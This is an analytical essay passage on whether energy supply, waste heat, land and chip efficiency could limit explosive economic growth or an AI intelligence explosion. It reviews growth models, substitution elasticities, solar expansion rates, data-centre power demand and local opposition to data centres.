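Erdil and Besiroglu agree that resource limits must eventually stop growth, but they think this won't happen soon enough to prevent explosive growth. People use about 0.01% as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold increase. Elsewhere in the same paper, they use less generous figures and get room for a 1,000-fold increase. At a growth rate of 30% a year, the difference between the two estimates is only about nine years of growth.

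Land is the tighter constraint in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimates. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand about 67-fold, which Erdil and Besiroglu round up to a hundredfold. They argue that even if output had to grow in step with energy and land, a hundredfold rise in GWP would be explosive if it took 20 years or less. This is slightly too generous, because a hundredfold rise over 20 years averages 26% a year, and averaging 30% would require it to happen within about 17.5 years.

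Erdil and Besiroglu's basic point also holds under the heat limits. Energy use could grow nearly 600-fold before causing 6 degrees of warming, and almost 70-fold before causing 0.6 degrees. It is hard to see how limits this distant could keep growth below 30% from the start. They say they can't think of a plausible scenario in which a fundamental limit, rather than the limits of human engineering, blocks growth early on.

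Davidson considers a related objection, that models in which output goes to infinity can't be trusted at all. He quotes the economist Robert Solow, who thought it one thing to predict that a quantity will eventually pass any bound and quite another to predict that it will "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Davidson answers that many good theories work only within a limited range. Newton's mechanics, for example, is accurate for cars but fails near the speed of light. Growth models will likewise fail as the economy nears its physical limits, but that is little reason to reject them before then.

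This is a reasonable defence of the models, but it isn't evidence that they are right within their range. People have tested Newton's mechanics on many moving objects, but nobody has observed an economy in which machines do all the work.

Davidson also considers an argument by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If a single essential task has a maximum possible productivity, that task could cap the productivity of the whole economy. Davidson replies that growth could stay fast even at the cap. Suppose that machines do everything, that output is A times the capital stock, and that A has reached its maximum. The economy then grows at

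g = sA − δ

where s is the share of output saved and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If each dollar of capital produces two dollars of output a year, people save 20% of output, and 10% of capital wears out, growth is 0.2 × 2 − 0.1, or 30%.

So a limit on technology need not stop explosive growth. But the capital in this equation also has to keep growing at 30%, and it consists of machines that need power, so the reply doesn't address a ceiling on energy.

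### How far computing can go

Better computing can raise AI capability without a matching rise in energy use, so an intelligence explosion might have much more room than GWP does. Davidson and colleagues tried to estimate that room in terms of effective compute, which counts better software as if it were extra computing power. If a new training method gets the same result from a tenth of the computation, effective compute has risen tenfold, or by one order of magnitude.

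One estimate of the room for better software is about 13 orders of magnitude. It draws on a comparison between AI training and human learning. A person's brain performs about 10^24 operations over a lifetime of learning, while the guess for training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, was 10^29. If each operation is equally useful in both cases, AI training would have to become 100,000 times (five orders of magnitude) more efficient to match the brain.

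But the brain is unlikely to be the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives studying, much of the material they learn from is low-quality, and evolution had to build the brain within biological constraints. Davidson and colleagues add 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for these reasons, which brings the total to between 9 and 17, and they take the midpoint of 13.

This is the largest of their estimates and also the least certain. The extra 4 to 12 orders of magnitude come from judgements about a learner that nobody has built, and the two ends of the range differ by a factor of 100 million. The comparison with the brain is better grounded because brains exist, but it still assumes that an operation in a brain is equivalent to one in a chip.

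The estimate for chip efficiency has a firmer basis in physics. Chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, and Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that current technology could improve about 200-fold. A higher ceiling is set by Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. Davidson and colleagues assume that each operation erases about ten bits, so the maximum is about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, roughly six orders of magnitude more than today. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory exceed this maximum.

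How much AI the Earth can power depends heavily on how much more energy-efficient chips become. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that 10^40 operations a year are physically feasible on Earth, enough for 10^17 virtual workers. With chips that perform 10^13 operations per joule, this would take about 180 times the sunlight striking the planet. With chips 200 times more efficient, it would take nearly all of that sunlight. At Landauer's limit, it would take only about 10 TW, roughly half of what the world uses now.

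The third estimate is for making more chips, which is limited by energy. Davidson and colleagues reckon that AI chips use 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could rise a hundredfold. They then assume that solar power on Earth could increase energy supply by a factor of 3,000. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's entire output from space would add nine more.

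The factor of 3,000 is optimistic. Multiplying 18 TW by 3,000 gives 54,000 TW, almost eight times Murphy's figure for panels on all land. Panels of 20% efficiency couldn't supply that much even if they covered the oceans as well. If perfect panels supplied it, the warming would be about 9 degrees by Balbi and Lingam's formula, which is past their first threshold.

By these estimates, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone could raise effective compute by up to 13 orders of magnitude. Better chips bring the total to 19, and mass production of chips brings it to 24 on Earth or 33 with all the Sun's energy. Davidson and colleagues call their work a rough research note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions. They also warn that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it reaches any of these limits.

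A trillionfold rise in effective compute does not imply a trillionfold rise in intelligence or output, because nobody knows how much each extra order of magnitude would add at that scale. But the totals hardly depend on the Earth's energy ceiling. If Murphy's figure for land-based solar power is the most the Earth can supply, the total for the largest explosion on Earth falls from 24 orders of magnitude to about 23.

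## Can energy supply grow fast enough to keep up?

The physical limits set by sunlight and waste heat are far enough away to allow decades of fast growth, but energy supply could become a bottleneck in the first years of an AI boom if it keeps growing at its usual 2% to 3% a year. How much this would slow growth depends mostly on how easily the economy can substitute other inputs for energy, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

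### Two extreme cases

Suppose that energy makes up 6% of the economy's costs and its supply grows 3% a year, while all other inputs, including machines and AI workers, grow 30% a year. If the elasticity of substitution is one, output is

Y = X^0.94 × E^0.06

where E is energy, X is all the other inputs combined, and the exponents are their shares of costs. Output growth is then roughly the average of the two growth rates, weighted by those shares: 0.94 × 30% + 0.06 × 3%, or about 28%. Slow energy growth costs the economy only two percentage points.

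Energy matters just as little in Erdil and Besiroglu's first model, where growth accelerates if β, the exponent on everything people can build, is above 0.68. If energy is the only input that can't expand, β is 0.94. Energy would have to make up about a third of all costs to stop growth from accelerating.

Now suppose that energy is a strict complement, with an elasticity of zero, so that every machine needs a fixed amount of it. Output is then

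Y = min(X, aE)

where a is the output the economy can get from each unit of energy. Once energy runs short, extra machines stand idle and output grows only as fast as aE. If energy supply grows 3% a year and efficiency improves by 1%, as it has recently, output grows about 4%.

An elasticity of one half lies between these cases. If every quantity starts at 1, the equation is 1/Y = 0.94/X + 0.06/(aE). The table compares the three cases over ten years, assuming efficiency improves 1% a year in each.

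| Elasticity of substitution | Output after ten years | Energy's share of costs by then |
|---|---|---|
| One | 12 times | 6% |
| One half | 9 times | 37% |
| Zero | 1.5 times | 100% |

In the middle case, growth starts at about 28% and falls to about 20% by the tenth year. With a moderate energy bottleneck, a boom would therefore start but then slow down.

The optimistic case also requires engineers to raise output per unit of energy by about 24% a year, compared with 1% now, so that output can grow 28% a year while energy use grows 3%.

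### Which case fits the evidence?

In the short run, the evidence favours the pessimistic case. Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson (2021), in *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity*, fitted an equation of this kind to US data on fossil fuels and found a very low short-run elasticity. Their *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021) uses a value of 0.02. The main evidence is that fuel's share of national income closely follows its price. When fuel became more expensive, people bought nearly as much and paid more, which suggests that they could not easily replace it.

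The economy adapted to higher energy prices much better over decades than in the short run. Between 1949 and 1973, US energy use per worker grew along with output per worker, and energy-saving technology hardly improved. After energy prices jumped in the 1970s, that technology improved quickly, and energy use per worker fell while output per worker kept rising. Hassler and colleagues conclude that consumption could keep growing even if energy prices rose forever, with only a modest share of income going to energy.

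In this model, the economy adapts through research. A fixed number of researchers can work either on saving energy or on making capital and labour more productive. When energy is expensive, more of them work on saving it, so the productivity of capital and labour grows more slowly.

Explosive growth would play out over years, a period longer than the short run but shorter than the long run. The economy might adapt to scarce energy faster than it did in the 1970s, partly because AI could add researchers. New designs would also spread quickly, since at 30% annual growth at least half of all machines would be less than three years old.

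In Hassler and colleagues' model, with the values they use, putting every researcher to work on saving energy would raise energy efficiency by 19% a year. If energy supply also grew 3% a year, output could grow about 23% a year, even with energy as a strict complement. These estimates are rough because they apply the model's formula far beyond the data behind it. Efficiency could also keep growing at that rate for only about four years if Murphy is right that the economy has about one doubling of efficiency left.

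### What growth models assume about energy

Sceptics in Hubbert's tradition complain that growth models leave out energy and minerals, or weight them only by their small share of costs. They are right that today's share is a poor guide to a world with far more machines and not much more power. Energy's share is small because energy is abundant and therefore cheap. With a low elasticity, the share would rise steeply as soon as energy became scarce, as the table shows. This weakens the usual defence of the models, that an input worth 6% of costs can't matter very much.

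The argument that minerals will limit growth is weaker, at least on past evidence. Hassler and colleagues show that the inflation-adjusted prices of copper, zinc and lead have had no lasting upward trend over more than a century, although the world now uses vastly more of all three. Mining has kept up with demand so far, but it has never had to keep up with demand growing 30% a year, and a new mine can take more than a decade to open.

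In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect that full automation could raise output growth towards the growth rate of computing power, which they put at 20% to 30% a year. They list energy supply, grid quality and cooling among the things that could slow AI down, but assume that energy will be "sufficiently available" because enough investment can overcome some of these constraints.

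That is a reasonable simplification in a paper about how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for growth. If energy slowed growth, there would be less to gain from taking the risk, which would strengthen their case for caution. But their growth forecast depends heavily on the assumption. They point out that when capital and labour are complements, accumulating capital can't sustain growth by itself, because labour holds it back. AI removes that obstacle by replacing labour, but it can't replace energy, which would hold growth back in the same way if energy and capital are also complements.

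Erdil and Besiroglu name land, energy and capital as the most likely bottlenecks to explosive growth. Economic growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the agricultural era, and in that time one new bottleneck appeared, when population stopped growing in step with output. From this history, they use a standard statistical rule for small samples to estimate a 40% chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth speeds up a further tenfold. The estimate is rough because it is based on a single event, and they treat it only as a starting point.

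They then lower the figure. Today's economy seems to be well above the 0.68 threshold, and building more digital workers could produce rapid growth for a while even if the economy fell below it. They also find that delays between investing and getting the new capital reduce growth only slightly. They cite China as a precedent for fast building, since its economy sustained growth of about 10% a year and peaked at about 15%. Explosive growth of 30% would need only twice that peak, and AI would help with the building. They conclude that slow-growing inputs are unlikely to block explosive growth, though they admit the acceleration might end before growth reaches 30%.

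For energy, however, they check only whether enough sunlight reaches the Earth, not how fast anyone could build the equipment to collect it. Their argument about capital covers this indirectly, because power stations are capital, but doubling China's best year and doing it worldwide is a much bigger step than they suggest.

### How fast can energy supply grow?

Past energy booms were much slower than 30% a year. The US booms that Hubbert studied ran at about 7% to 8% a year. China's electricity output roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010, or about 12% growth a year. Some smaller countries, including South Korea, grew faster when they industrialised from a very low base.

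Solar power is already growing at close to the required rate. *Global Electricity Review 2025*, from the energy research group Ember, reports that solar generation grew 29% in 2024 and reached about 7% of the world's electricity. Solar output averaged about 0.24 TW, compared with the world's total energy use of 18 TW.

Solar supplies so little of the world's energy that even fast growth would take a long time to speed up the total. If solar kept growing 30% a year and everything else stayed flat, total energy supply would still be growing only about 5% a year after a decade. Solar would need about 16 years to match all of today's energy use, though it could replace fuels sooner because electric motors and heat pumps waste less energy than engines and boilers. Even so, a boom that started now would have to run for years on an energy supply growing at single-digit rates.

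Solar panels also take energy to make. The energy payback time is how long a panel must run to produce as much energy as went into making it, and for a modern panel in a reasonably sunny place it is about a year. The share of solar output that the industry needs for its own expansion is roughly

share = g × T

where g is the yearly growth rate and T is the payback time in years. At 30% growth and a one-year payback, the industry uses 30% of its output to grow, and the other 70% is available for everything else. Since both parts grow at 30%, energy payback reduces the amount of energy available at any time without preventing rapid growth.

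Longer delays make this much harder. If the energy goes in d years before the panels start working, the share becomes g × T × (1 + g)^d, because the new panels must keep pace with an industry that will be larger by then. A two-year delay raises the share from 30% to 51%. If batteries, power lines and new factories also doubled the payback time to two years, the share would be 101%, and the industry could grow at 30% a year only by taking energy from other sources.

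These calculations assume that each new panel takes as much effort as the last. In Hassler and colleagues' model of renewable energy, however, a fixed supply of something like land makes expansion increasingly expensive. With the value they chose for this effect, doubling output quadruples the cost, so 30% annual growth in renewable energy would require spending on it to grow 69% a year. They chose the value as an illustration and didn't estimate it. It looks too pessimistic for the early years of a boom because so much land is still free of panels, though good sites near existing power lines could run out much sooner.

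### Power for data centres

AI needs far less energy than the whole economy would. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and projects that they will use about 945 by 2030. That is growth of about 15% a year, but data centres would still use only about 3% of the world's electricity in 2030.

Even a very large digital workforce might not need much more electricity. A chip that performs 10^13 operations per joule would draw 100 watts to match the 10^15 operations a second that Erdil and Besiroglu assume for a brain. At that rate, 3.5 billion digital workers, about the number of people who now have jobs, would draw 0.35 TW, which is about a tenth of the world's electricity and seven times what data centres use today. Data centres' electricity use would reach that level in about 14 years if it grew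 15% a year, and in just over seven years if it grew 30%. Cooling and idle time would raise the figure, and better chips would lower it. If the brain does ten times as much computing as assumed, the same workforce would need about as much electricity as the world now generates.

The energy problem for explosive growth comes mainly from the goods AI workers would make and move. Writing software takes little power beyond what the chips use, but making more steel, cement and robots, and transporting more goods, would take more energy.

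Data centres have a more immediate problem, because they need a lot of power in one place and many people don't want one nearby. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures to restrict data-centre construction (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026), and the industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. In a Gallup poll, 71% of people opposed having an AI data centre built in their area (cited in Washington Examiner, *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers*).

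State politicians have begun to respond. Pennsylvania governor Josh Shapiro had generally supported data centres but recently signed an executive order with new rules for approving them, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms*. Texas governor Greg Abbott endorsed an audit of data-centre development.

A developer who loses a vote in one town can try another town or country, so opposition in forty towns can't stop a worldwide industry. But each move takes time, and delays make 30% growth difficult. Opposition could also spread to the power lines and solar farms that a larger economy would need. If only part of the world agreed to build, GWP would grow much more slowly at first. A country that produces a fifth of world output and grows 30% a year would add only six percentage points to GWP growth.

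### Would an intelligence explosion run short of power?

The software feedback loop needs little new power unless AI research depends on ever larger experiments. The question is whether AI researchers can substitute for computing, as machines might for energy. If a million AI researchers could make up for limited computing by designing cleverer experiments, software could improve rapidly on a fixed power supply. But if every new idea had to be tested at close to the scale of the largest training runs, most of those researchers would be waiting for chips.

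Recent AI progress has come from both more computing and better software. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third each year. Improvements made after the main training run add roughly another factor of three a year, by an informal estimate from the AI company Anthropic. Together, these gains multiply to about 40-fold a year. If computing stopped growing and software kept improving at the same pace, the combined gain would still be about ninefold a year.

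But software might not keep improving at that pace, because researchers made those improvements while their computing budgets were growing rapidly. We can't tell from the past figures how much of the improvement came from having more ideas and how much from having more chips to test them on.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although some parts of the research are becoming automated with people still involved. But Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's earlier trend, which Google credited to more computing and organisational investment, as Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's explanation supports the view that progress still depends heavily on hardware, and therefore on power.

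A month later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than a loop that runs by itself. The two statements may be compatible, because AI could help a great deal with this work without yet making the whole process measurably faster. The safety report is better evidence on speed because it was designed to assess acceleration, while "a major factor" is vague.

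Even if research does need more computing, energy might not stop a short intelligence explosion. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the power needed for the largest training runs was doubling every year. If the power used by all AI computing also doubled every year, starting from 0.2% of the world's electricity (the middle of Davidson and colleagues' range), it would reach 0.8% after two years and equal all the electricity the world now generates after nine. AI companies could get the 0.8% by outbidding other users, provided they could obtain the chips and grid connections. An explosion that took a year or two could be over before energy became scarce, while one that took a decade would depend on how fast people could build power plants.
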